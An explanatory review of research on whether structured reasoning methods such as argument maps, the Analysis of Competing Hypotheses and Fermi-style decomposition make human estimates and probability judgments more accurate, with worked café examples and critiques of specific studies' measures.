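# Whether argument mapping and structured decomposition make human reasoning more accurate

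## What structured reasoning is meant to improve, and how improvement is measured

Structured reasoning commonly refers to methods that make a person write out a judgment in parts instead of forming it all at once. The person might split a question into smaller ones, diagram the reasons for and against a claim, or set out the evidence in a table. Universities teach these methods in critical thinking courses, and intelligence agencies train their analysts in them. Several proposals for supervising AI systems also depend on people judging small pieces of a problem more reliably than the whole. Given how popular these methods are, researchers have run fewer tests than one might expect of whether people who use them get more answers right.

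### One question, four ways of answering it

A global judgment is a direct answer to a whole question, however much thought lies behind it. Suppose a café opened near a station in January, and someone asks whether it will make a profit in its first year. Most people would immediately say yes, because it always looks busy.

Decomposition means splitting the question into parts, judging each part and combining the answers, a step called recombination. The café might serve 90 customers a day, each spending $8, on 310 days of the year. Recombination here is arithmetic. The café takes in $223,200, and if rent, wages and supplies cost $230,000, it loses $6,800.

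An argument map is a tree diagram in which boxes hold claims and lines show which claims support or oppose which. In the convention taught by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, the conclusion, such as "The café will make a profit", sits at the top. Below it, "The café is beside a station" and "Commuters buy coffee on the way to work" share a frame because neither supports the conclusion without the other. "The owner's last café made money" has its own line. An objection, "A chain has opened across the road", is attached to the claim it opposes. Reed, Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, call premises that need each other linked, and premises that work separately convergent. The difference matters when a premise turns out to be false. If commuters bring coffee from home, the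 station is irrelevant, but the owner's record still counts. The map has no rule for combining the claims, so the person using it has to judge how they weigh up overall.

An evidence matrix starts from the rival answers. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the best-known method of this kind, the analyst writes the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row asking how well that item fits each hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe a scale from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent), on which only the negative scores count towards the total. For the café it might look like this:

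| Evidence | Profit | Breaks even | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue at 8 a.m. on weekdays | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Owner has cut the afternoon hours | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| A chain has opened across the road | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Owner is advertising for a second barista | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total of the negative scores | −2 | 0 | −3 |

In analysis of competing hypotheses, the rule is to pick the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer, the CIA officer who developed the method, considered this ranking rough. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells analysts that they, "not the matrix, must make the decision".

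The same invented café has now been described as making a profit, making a loss and doing neither. Its accounts will eventually show which is correct, and any study of whether structure helps needs a comparable way to check people's answers.

### Where the idea came from

Argument diagrams go back to *Elements of Logic*, a textbook by Richard Whately, an English logician and archbishop of Dublin. Whately printed a tree with an "Ultimate Conclusion" above the premises that prove it, each supported by premises of its own. Reed and colleagues cite the 1836 edition. In *Earliest argument map*, van Gelder (2009) dates the book's first publication to 1826 and points out that the drawing is a template containing no actual argument.

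In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa wrote that "the spirit of decision analysis is to divide and conquer". *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999; CIA, 1999), a collection of articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, quotes Raiffa and explains why dividing a problem should help. People can keep about seven things in working memory, and the relations among them multiply fast. Four variables have six possible pairings, and eight have 28. Heuer therefore advises writing the problem down, as most people do when they have to multiply 46 by 78. He also cites a 1772 letter by Benjamin Franklin, who thought hard decisions are hard because the reasons for and against are never all in mind together. Franklin listed the reasons in two columns over several days and struck out the ones that balanced.

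The multiplication example makes the theory look slightly stronger than it is, because arithmetic has an exact rule for combining the parts. Franklin had to estimate the weight of each reason, and he conceded that such weights lack the precision of algebra. Writing things down reduces the load on memory in both cases, but it doesn't determine how much a reason should count.

By his own account, Heuer read the psychological research on judgment, picked out the findings that seemed most relevant and translated them for analysts. This is a sensible way to design a method, but it doesn't test whether the method works, and the ACH chapter still presents the procedure as a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Agencies came to call ACH and similar methods structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures that they teach analysts to reduce bias. A 2004 US law, passed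 after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, made such techniques mandatory in intelligence production, as Mandel and colleagues recount, although few people had checked whether they worked.

### Better answers, better reasoners, surer people

The claim that structured reasoning "helps people think" is too loose to test because it could refer to three separate effects: people may do better while using a structure, reason better afterwards without it, or feel surer of their conclusions. Any of these can occur alone. For example, a shopping list helps a shopper bring home more of what the household needs, but a month later, without the list, the shopper's memory is probably no better than before. Carrying a list also makes people feel that they have forgotten nothing, even if whoever wrote it left something out.

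To test whether people do better while using a structure, researchers give it to one group and give another group only the question. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, did this with 280 volunteers. Some estimated quantities directly, such as the number of car accidents in a year, and others estimated the parts of each quantity.

If structured reasoning teaches a lasting skill, people should still reason better when they no longer use the structure. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, distinguishes performance on a given task from learning, and the evidence he reviews comes from general critical thinking tests that students take at the beginning and end of a course. A student who learns to draw good maps but scores no higher on such a test has not shown an improvement in general critical thinking.

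Confidence has to be measured separately from accuracy. MacGregor and Armstrong asked volunteers how likely it was that each estimate lay within 10% of the truth, so they could compare how sure people felt with how often they were right. Added confidence does no harm if accuracy rises with it, but people who become surer without becoming more accurate are arguably worse off, since they have less reason to check their estimates.

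### Measuring accuracy

For quantities, the usual measure is the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of estimating the circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. If the magazine sold 200,000 copies, guesses of 50,000 and 800,000 would both score 4, and a perfect guess would score 1. They average the ratios across people using the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of a single very inaccurate guess. For example, the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4, while the arithmetic mean is 5.

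The appropriate measure for probabilities is mean absolute error, the average distance between the probabilities a person gave and the correct ones. If the correct chances of profit, breaking even and loss are 45%, 25% and 30%, and someone answers 60%, 25% and 15%, the gaps are 15, 0 and 15 points, so the mean absolute error is 10 points, or 0.10. This score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. On the task Mandel and colleagues set, simulated answers drawn at random had an error of 0.33, so an analyst with an error of 0.30 would have done barely better than chance.

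Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 80% confidence and gets six right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but their answers are useless.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Mandel and colleagues give the example of an analyst who assigns 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so at least one number is wrong whatever the facts are. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives the closest set that adds up to 1. Totals above 1 are a well-known result of the unpacking effect, the tendency of people to give an event more total probability when they judge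 a list of its cases separately.

The effect size d compares two groups. It is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If students who drew maps average 68 on a test, other students average 64 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.4. If the standard deviation is 5, the same four-point difference gives a d of 0.8. By the usual rule of thumb, which van Gelder repeats, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Mandel and colleagues explain that at a d of 0.45, a random member of the better group beats a random member of the other group 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Even a "medium" effect therefore leaves a great deal of overlap between the groups.

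### Why the design of a study matters

The same d can come from different comparisons, and some of them are poor evidence about whether structure improves reasoning. In the ideal trial that van Gelder describes, researchers randomly assign a large number of students to two critical thinking courses that differ only in the use of argument maps, then give everyone the same test. Random assignment matters because students who choose a mapping course may already be keener or better at reasoning. The courses need to be otherwise the same because extra practice, feedback or attention could raise scores even if the maps had no effect. When van Gelder wrote, nobody had run such a trial. Universities find it awkward to run two versions of a course, and it is hard to keep the content and the students' motivation the same in both.

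Most researchers have instead tested the same students before and after a course. But the students would have changed anyway, because they have spent several more months at university and have seen this kind of test before. They may also try harder the second time, or less hard. Changes like these can be large in medical trials. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* pooled the control groups of 280 trials, whose members received only their usual care or a place on a waiting list. Control patients overall improved by 0.51 standard deviations between the first and last measurements, and those on waiting lists by 0.37. A before-and-after study would have attributed all of that improvement to the therapy. Before-and-after studies of students have the same problem, but these figures don't apply to them, because students probably change less than depressed patients,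 who tend to join a trial when they are at a low point.

To correct for this, Van Gelder subtracts the gain that other studies report for ordinary students. This is better than making no correction, but those students took different tests at different universities, and converting the results to effect sizes does not make them equivalent. In *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”*, Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) found that different ways of calculating effect sizes for psychological treatments can give very different results, especially when researchers use before-and-after changes. They recommend comparing the groups' final scores in randomised trials.

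Even with random assignment, groups can differ in more than the method they use. Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two halves. One half took ACH training and then used the method on a test problem, while the other half worked in their own way and took the training later. If the ACH group had done better, the extra teaching might have been the reason, but it did no better. In MacGregor and Armstrong's study, the groups differed in time per problem. Because working through the parts takes longer, they gave the decomposition group half as many problems, so an advantage for decomposition could in principle come from spending more minutes on each question.

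### When there is no answer key

Researchers can check estimates of magazine sales against an almanac, but they have no comparable source for many of the judgments that people most want to improve, such as whether a government means its threats or whether another policy would have prevented a war. Even when it is known whether a predicted event happened, that one outcome cannot refute a forecast of 70%.

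One way around this is to use a fictional case. Mandel and colleagues described a region with four tribes, told the analysts how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, and asked which tribe a detained man belonged to. They computed the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Even these answers depend on assuming that the characteristics are independent of one another within a tribe, which the researchers acknowledge the task did not require.

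The other way to measure accuracy is to wait and score forecasts against what happens. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), an article that shares its title with Heuer's book, describes experts who made forecasts up to five years ahead from 1988, on questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models. The article also reports that the National Academy of Sciences called for systematic tracking of the accuracy of analysts' forecasts, which led to a forecasting competition. Scoring many forecasts reduces the effect of luck in any single outcome. Tournaments can also test lasting skill. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training in avoiding biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control condition.

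Many studies do neither and score something easier, such as coherence, which can be checked without knowing any facts about the case. Chances of 95%, 3% and 2% add up to 100% whether the café thrives or closes, so their coherence doesn't show that they are accurate.

Graders can read the reasoning and mark it. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1993 to 1996, did much the same with papers his analysts had already published. According to the introduction to Heuer's book, he found no discernible argument in roughly a third of the papers meant to assist policymakers and a flawed argument in another third. He was judging the arguments, not the accuracy of the forecasts. In his foreword to the same book, MacEachin recalls logically valid forecasts, built on plausible premises and backed by near-unanimous agreement, that proved "dead wrong". A grader would presumably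 have given them good marks. Graders may also reward a tidy layout, which a structured method supplies.

ACH researchers have favoured reduced bias as a stand-in for accuracy. According to Mandel and colleagues, virtually all the published studies left out numerical measures of accuracy and looked at such things as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. But reducing bias can make a judgement less accurate. Suppose someone puts the chance of the café failing at 80%, partly out of stubbornness, when the evidence supports 75%. If a procedure makes them give the other side a fuller hearing and they move to 50%, they are less stubborn, but their error has grown from 5 points to 25.

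## Estimating a number by multiplying estimates of its parts

The figure for the café's takings came from multiplying three guesses: customers per day, spending per customer and days open. People often call this a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who don't know the height of the Eiffel Tower but picture it as a building of 100 storeys, each about 3.5 metres high. Their answer, 350 metres, is only 26 metres off.

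This is probably the easiest form of decomposition to test, because the true value is usually in an almanac and the parts multiply to exactly the quantity being estimated. For example, a shop's takings equal customers per day times average spending per customer times days open. Any error in the answer must therefore come from the guesses, so one can also work out in advance when splitting a question should help.

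### When splitting should help

People who multiply estimates multiply their errors too. If someone estimating a café's takings guesses twice the real number of customers and three times the real spending per customer, their estimate will be six times the real takings. If we define the error of an estimate as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value, the error in the takings is the sum of the errors in the parts. A perfect estimate has an error of 0, one that is ten times the true value has an error of 1, and one that is a tenth of the true value has an error of −1.

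Now suppose many people estimate the same two parts. Their errors on each part have an average, called the bias, and a standard deviation, called the spread. The bias of the product is the sum of the two biases. Its spread, s, follows the usual rule for the variance of a sum:

s² = s₁² + s₂² + 2ρ·s₁·s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of the parts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated, positive if people who overestimate one part tend to overestimate the other, and negative if the errors tend to offset each other.

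Suppose direct guesses at the whole have a spread of 1.0 and no bias, so that a guess one standard deviation out is wrong by a factor of ten. The formula gives these results for two parts:

| Spread of each part | Correlation of errors | Spread of the product | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.13 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.60 | 40 |

Each part is easier to estimate than the whole in all four rows, yet splitting makes the answer worse in the bottom two. Breaking a hard question into easier ones, as is commonly advised, therefore helps only if the parts are easier by a wide enough margin, and the margin needed grows with the number of parts. If the parts are equal and their errors unrelated, each part's spread must be below 0.71 to beat the direct guess with two parts, below 0.5 with four, and below 0.33 with nine.

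When estimates are multiplied, unrelated errors partly cancel, so two errors of 0.4 produce a spread of 0.57, not 0.8. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) gave the cancelling of errors as one reason to expect decomposition to work. But unless the errors are negatively correlated, the product is always less certain than its least certain part. Averaging several people's guesses of the same quantity, by contrast, shrinks random error.

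Errors in the parts can also be positively correlated. Someone who pictures a fashionable café may overestimate both the queue and the bill. MacGregor and Armstrong calculate that if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review chapter, describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors. An error in one part matters less in a sum. If a shop has ten equal departments and the manager doubles the estimate for one of them, the estimate of total sales rises by 10%, whereas doubling any one factor in a product doubles the answer. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a related expression for random error when the quantity is a probability.

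Bias can matter even more than spread. If people overestimate each of four parts by 50%, their final estimate is about five times the true value, and recruiting more people to make the same estimates won't help. But splitting can also remove a bias that people have about the whole and not about the parts. This is plausible for very large numbers, since MacGregor and Armstrong expected people with no feel for tens of millions to settle on a smaller, more "reasonable" number.

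### Polaroid film, tobacco and postcards

Armstrong and colleagues gave 151 students at the Wharton School in Philadelphia up to five questions. About half the students answered directly, and the others estimated parts, which the researchers then multiplied. The quantities were the number of families in the United States (57 million), high-school dropouts in a year (2.69 million), packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year (51 million), pounds of tobacco produced in a year (1.8 billion), and handwritten postcards that Philadelphia schools sent in for a radio station's contest (66.5 million).

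Two of the researchers and another professor decided how to split each question before they knew the answers. They chose parts that people would know something about and used percentages where they could, because a percentage can't be wildly too high. To estimate the number of high-school dropouts in a year, students estimated the US population, the percentage in school, the percentage of those who were in high school, and the percentage of high-school students who dropped out that year. The tobacco question needed 14 numbers, including how many cigars there are in a pound.

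The table gives the median error ratio for direct answers, then for split answers, in the three groups of students that the researchers tested.

| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| Dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Tobacco | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
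| Postcards | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Splitting did better than answering directly in 11 of the 13 comparisons, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Nine of the differences were statistically significant. Splitting also prevented many of the worst answers. On tobacco, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split answers. Cash prizes for the most accurate students in group 2 made no clear difference.

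The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. With about 25 students in each cell, the median error of direct guesses about tobacco ranged from 9 to 103, so the gain from splitting could appear to be anywhere from less than twofold to almost fiftyfold. Even with splitting, the typical answer to the postcard question was wrong by a factor of about 150 or more. People who study estimation make mistakes too. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 article originally mistakenly gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and that other writers repeated the figure without questioning it.

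Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that splitting helps most where people know least. They measured the gain by subtracting one error ratio from the other, which almost guarantees that conclusion, because an error ratio of 831 can fall by hundreds while one of 1.3 can fall by at most 0.3. Dividing the ratios is a fairer measure. By that measure, splitting reduced error in group 2 by a factor of 1.0 for families, 2.3 for dropouts, 1.5 for film, 2.4 for tobacco and 5.6 for postcards. The pattern still holds, but it is much weaker. The family question also suggests that a large answer doesn't by itself make direct guesses bad. Its answer has eight digits, but students could guess it well because they knew roughly how many people lived in the country.

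MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar comparison in 1988 with 45 people and 16 problems, such as estimating the value of cars imported into the United States. MacGregor and Armstrong later sorted these problems by the size of the true answer and by how much people disagreed about it. On six problems with large answers and wide disagreement, the median error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for estimates made by multiplying parts. On five problems with smaller answers and close agreement, such as the number of physicians, the ratio was 1.8 for direct estimates and 2.3 for multiplied ones. The other five problems fit neither category.

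These error ratios are for the average estimate of a whole group, not for individual estimates. Averaging removes much of the random error, so an error of 99.3 must be mostly bias. On the large problems, people as a group were far off in the same direction, and splitting the problems into parts removed most of that shared error.

### Ten problems and 280 volunteers

MacGregor and Armstrong had found this pattern by sorting old results, so they needed new problems to test it. They chose four quantities with small true values and six with large ones, and randomly assigned 280 volunteers to the two methods. Each cell of the experiment had 30 to 65 people. The last column of the table, which isn't in their paper, is the direct error divided by the split error, so a number above 1 means that splitting had the smaller error.

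| Quantity | True value | Direct error ratio | Split error ratio | Direct ÷ split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
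| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

The results broadly matched the prediction. Splitting reduced the error on five of the six large quantities, although the difference was statistically significant only for area, car accidents and wheat. It increased the error on three of the four small quantities.

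MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", which is misleading. They subtracted the split error ratio from the direct one for each problem and took the median difference, 19.78. But a difference of 20 could be a fall from 21 to 1, which is a roughly twentyfold improvement, or a fall from 120 to 100, which is a much smaller one. The median of the ratios in the last column is about 4, so "fourfold" is a better description. Subtracting also exaggerates the harm on small quantities. They put the harm at 458%, but the median ratio implies that errors were about 40% larger with splitting than with direct estimation.

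Even the fourfold figure rests on only six problems. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined a large quantity as one with more than seven digits, then relaxed this to seven or more after analysing the earlier studies. The area of the United States has exactly seven digits, so it counts as large only under the relaxed definition. The median gain on the other five problems is only 1.7. The 280 volunteers give a good idea of how people handle the study's ten problems, but ten problems are a small sample of the things people might want to estimate.

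The figure for car accidents, the biggest success in the table, also seems to contain a mistake. According to the paper, the lowest quarter of split estimates were at or below about 1.2 million, too low by a factor of at least 20, and the highest quarter were at or above about 63 million, too high by a factor of at least 2.6. Those errors alone would make the average error ratio at least about 2.7, yet the paper gives 1.86, so either the quartiles or the average must be wrong. Even if the true average were 2.7, splitting would still have helped a great deal, and the median across problems would hardly change.

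### Why Argentine immigrants went wrong

In the experiment, splitting the estimate into parts worked worst for the number of Argentine immigrants, which was 2,800. People who guessed the number directly did reasonably well, with the middle half of their answers running from 2,000 to 20,000. The middle half of the split estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, and more than three-quarters of the people who used the split were too high.

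MacGregor and Armstrong point out that the split didn't meet the conditions for success. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, and their errors on the parts weren't independent. The formula implies that a split like that must widen the spread.

The starting point probably caused the bias. The split included the US population, which was about 250 million at the time. To reach 2,800, the other parts had to multiply to about one in 90,000, and few people can judge a fraction that small, even though they could roughly guess the original number. Starting from the total number of immigrants might have worked better, because the share from one country is a more ordinary percentage. The volunteers were also unsure of the US population, and their median estimate was wrong by a factor of almost two. Giving them the correct figure would have removed that factor but still left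 an error far above 4.89.

At least three-quarters of the split estimates were also too high for wheat and athletic shoes, and almost as many were too high for men's trousers. The middle half of the direct guesses had included the true value for wheat and shoes, and had just missed it for trousers. Splitting the wheat problem still improved accuracy because the direct guesses varied so widely, with the middle half alone ranging from about 15 million to 30 billion bushels. For shoes, splitting brought the estimates closer together, but around the wrong number, and accuracy barely improved.

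MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a procedure for deciding when to split an estimate into parts. An analyst first asks how much people know about the quantity. If people are very unsure, 20 of them make trial estimates, and the analyst considers splitting if the top quarter of those estimates average seven digits or more. The analyst then compares how widely people disagree in their direct estimates, their estimates of the parts and the recombined answers, and keeps the direct estimate if people disagree less about it.

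For the six large quantities, choosing the method whose estimates disagreed less would have picked the more accurate method five times. It would have failed on car accidents, where splitting helped most. The middle half of the direct guesses there were fairly close together, between 100,000 and 1.5 million, but far too low. Measuring disagreement can't detect a bias that all the guessers share. These results are also not a fair test of the procedure, because its designers based it on them.

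### When people give ranges instead of single numbers

A company deciding how much stock to buy usually wants a range as well as a best guess. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) tested whether decomposition improves the probability distributions people give for unknown quantities. The distributions were neither more accurate nor better calibrated with decomposition.

This result is a problem for the simple argument for splitting, because the experiment seems to have met two of the argument's main conditions. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion and colleagues supplied the US population instead of making people guess it, and participants reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. But people can find the parts easier and still err in the same direction on each one. Suppose direct guesses are about a third of the true value. If people overestimate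 each of three parts by only about 50%, the product is about three times the true value, so it is off by about the same factor as the direct guesses.

A mild reversal of this kind, from too low to too high, occurred in an experiment where people added parts together. In *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory*, participants who first estimated the total length of a crime were slightly too low on average, with a log error of −0.048. The sum of their estimates for its segments was slightly too high, at 0.033, and the spread hardly changed.

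Hora, Dodd and Hora, also in 1993, found instead that decomposition made the ranges people gave better calibrated. MacGregor and Armstrong report that the decomposed estimates were also more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. Three quantities are too few to refute Henrion and colleagues, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

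Splitting an estimate into parts does not automatically change its calibration. Suppose someone gives ranges for two parts that are each half the correct width. If the errors are independent, combining the ranges correctly gives a range for the product that is also half the correct width. If the errors are perfectly correlated but the calculation treats them as independent, the final range is only about a third of the correct width. Calibration improves when people judge their own uncertainty better on the parts than on the whole, which may depend on the questions.

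The same reasoning explains much of the disagreement about accuracy. The experiments differ in how biased the direct guesses were, and a badly biased guess is easy to improve on. They also differ in how the question was split, which can introduce other biases. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, gives two more reasons splitting can backfire. People may find the parts less familiar than the whole, and they may get tired of making so many judgments. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that some proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith", and they were surprised by how few researchers had compared split forecasts with direct ones in the previous 25 years.

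### Making the split as well as the estimates

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers decided how to split each problem into parts. People estimating in everyday life have to do this difficult step themselves. Armstrong and colleagues briefly tested the effect of this by asking 11 students to split two problems themselves and giving another 11 ready-made splits. The students who made their own splits did worse on both problems, but with so few people the differences weren't statistically significant.

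Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, tried teaching people to build a calculation from facts they knew or could estimate. Participants were asked questions they were unlikely to know the answer to, and for each one had to say whether a given wrong answer was too high or too low. After four questions, they worked through tutorials on the method, then wrote out a calculation for each of four more questions.

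In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, most people learned to write usable calculations, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, where guessing at random would give 50%. The improvement was only marginally significant, and practice on the first four questions could account for some of it. The task may also have hidden some of the benefit, since a person whose estimate improves from ten times too high to twice too high can still give the same answer to "too high or too low?"

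Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that false beliefs about the facts in a calculation could seriously bias the result. The United States had about 250 million people at the time, so anyone who was sure it had 500 million would have got an answer twice too high, even if they had split the problem well. A direct guess might have avoided the false fact. The obvious remedy is to look up any part that someone has already counted, because in the formula a known part contributes no bias and no spread. Most experiments rule this out by design, so they may understate the value of splitting in office work, where one of the main benefits could be that it shows people what to look up.

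People can also combine estimates from two methods. MacGregor and Armstrong mention a 1991 experiment by MacGregor and Lichtenstein in which people estimated a quantity by two methods and then revised their estimates, usually settling on a number in between. If one estimate is too low and the other too high, a compromise could be more accurate than either.

### Tests since 2015

The experiments from 1975 to 1994 tested Fermi problems under another name, although *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford’s law* (2023) states that there were "no empirical studies into the effectiveness of Fermi problems". The 2023 experiment presented the same questions with and without sub-questions, and the sub-questions didn't make people's estimates more accurate. One null result doesn't rule out a benefit for large unfamiliar quantities, but it is evidence against the idea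 that a list of sub-questions reliably improves estimates.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues published a more favourable set of experiments in August 2026. They had groups of four people in Argentina discuss estimation questions in online chatrooms. In their first study, with 125 groups, independent raters scored how far each conversation broke the problem into parts. Groups that broke the problem down more tended to make smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). These groups hadn't started with better individual guesses, and longer conversations weren't significantly more accurate, so neither initial accuracy nor conversation length seems to explain the difference.

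The second study randomly assigned 60 groups to one of two instructions, either to break the problem into smaller estimates or to share initial guesses and combine them. The groups told to split the problem had smaller errors, with an effect size d of 0.26. The difference was statistically significant on the researchers' main test (p = 0.039), but the 95% confidence interval for d runs from −0.09 to 0.61, which includes zero. The comparison also doesn't show whether the instruction to split is better than no instruction, since pooling first guesses might discourage a group from thinking further.

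Missing conversations are a bigger worry. Raters scored 90 conversations from the splitting condition and 89 from the sharing condition, but the comparison of errors includes only 60 and 69. A third of the splitting conversations are missing, compared with 22% of the sharing conversations. The researchers had committed in advance to dropping estimates that were very far from the median, and some groups may not have reached an answer. Bad splits produce wild estimates, so if the missing conversations ended in such estimates, leaving them out would make splitting look more accurate than it was.

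In the third study, everyone was told to split questions into parts, but 80 people worked alone and 80 worked in groups of four. Those working alone improved more on the questions they split (d = 0.56) than on those they simply answered again (d = 0.17). They also spent more time on the questions they split, and the experiment didn't test whether spending that time without splitting would have helped as much, so the extra improvement may have come from extra thought. Groups ended with smaller errors than individuals. People in groups used more phrases such as "too much" and "too little", which suggests that they were correcting one another's estimates. If someone notices that a building can't have 500 steps per floor, the group can correct that estimate before multiplying.

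Experiments on ordering stock also show how errors in the parts affect the result, although the calculation isn't purely a product. A shop that orders newspapers before knowing how many it will sell loses money on unsold copies and misses profit when it runs out. In *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making* (2017), people either chose an order directly or gave a sales forecast, an estimate of its uncertainty and a target for how often the shop should have enough copies. Splitting the decision could improve it, but could also do worse than ordering directly if demand was too unpredictable or if unsold copies cost more than missed sales, because people then tended to set the target too high.

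That last condition is consistent with the advice to split when uncertainty is high, because the two involve different kinds of uncertainty. The number of car accidents last year is a fixed fact that people don't know but can estimate from things they know better. Tomorrow's demand for newspapers is partly random, and no set of sub-questions can remove the randomness.

Dividing the work between people may help even then. In *Two heads are better than one*, an experiment on sharing such tasks, dividing the decision improved performance when the decision was harder, including when demand was very uncertain. Participants adjusted their own part to offset their partner's errors, which makes the correlation ρ in the formula negative, so the errors begin to cancel. This requires people to see each other's estimates, so it can't happen when each person judges a part in isolation.

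## Splitting an event into cases or steps to judge its probability

A bank considering a loan to the café's owner may care more about how likely the café is to close within a year than about how many coffees she sells. People can estimate a probability like this by listing the separate ways the café could close, such as running out of money, losing its lease or the owner falling ill, and adding up their probabilities. They can also list the steps that an outcome requires, such as everything that has to go right before the owner can open a second café, and multiply the probabilities of those steps.

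Both methods follow the rules of probability, so neither would change the answer if people judged the parts perfectly. In practice, listing cases tends to raise the estimate and multiplying steps tends to lower it. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore often get it by choosing how to split the question, even if they judge every part honestly.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

Suppose a café owner has to complete seven steps to open a second café by next summer: make a profit, find premises, agree a lease, get a loan, get planning permission, finish the building work and hire staff. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of completing all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 90% each it is about 48%, and at 95% about 70%. Raising the estimate for each step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the answer, and few people can reliably tell those two chances apart.

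Multiplying probabilities does keep people from breaking the conjunction rule, which states that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) discusses how intuitive judgments often break this rule, because a combination of events can fit people's picture of a situation better than one of the events alone. For example, "the café makes a profit and the owner opens a second one" may seem likelier than "the owner opens a second café" because it is a good story. Multiplying rules out this error because a product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor.

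The probabilities have to be conditional, which means judging each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. For two steps, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose the café has a 60% chance of making a profit, and the owner has a 60% chance of getting a loan. If banks mostly lend to profitable cafés, her chance of a loan given a profit might be 90%. The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, but multiplying the two separate chances gives 36%. With more steps the error can be much larger. If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance, and whether they all succeeded or all failed depended only on the local economy, the chance of all seven succeeding would be 80%, but multiplying would give 21%. Multiplying gives an answer that is too high when success at one step makes another less likely, for example if expensive building work leaves less money for staff.

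Conditional probabilities are hard to judge late in a chain of steps. To judge the seventh step properly, people have to imagine that the first six have gone well, which would itself be evidence that the owner is good at this or that the economy is strong. People who consider only what they know about the owner today will probably set the probability too low.

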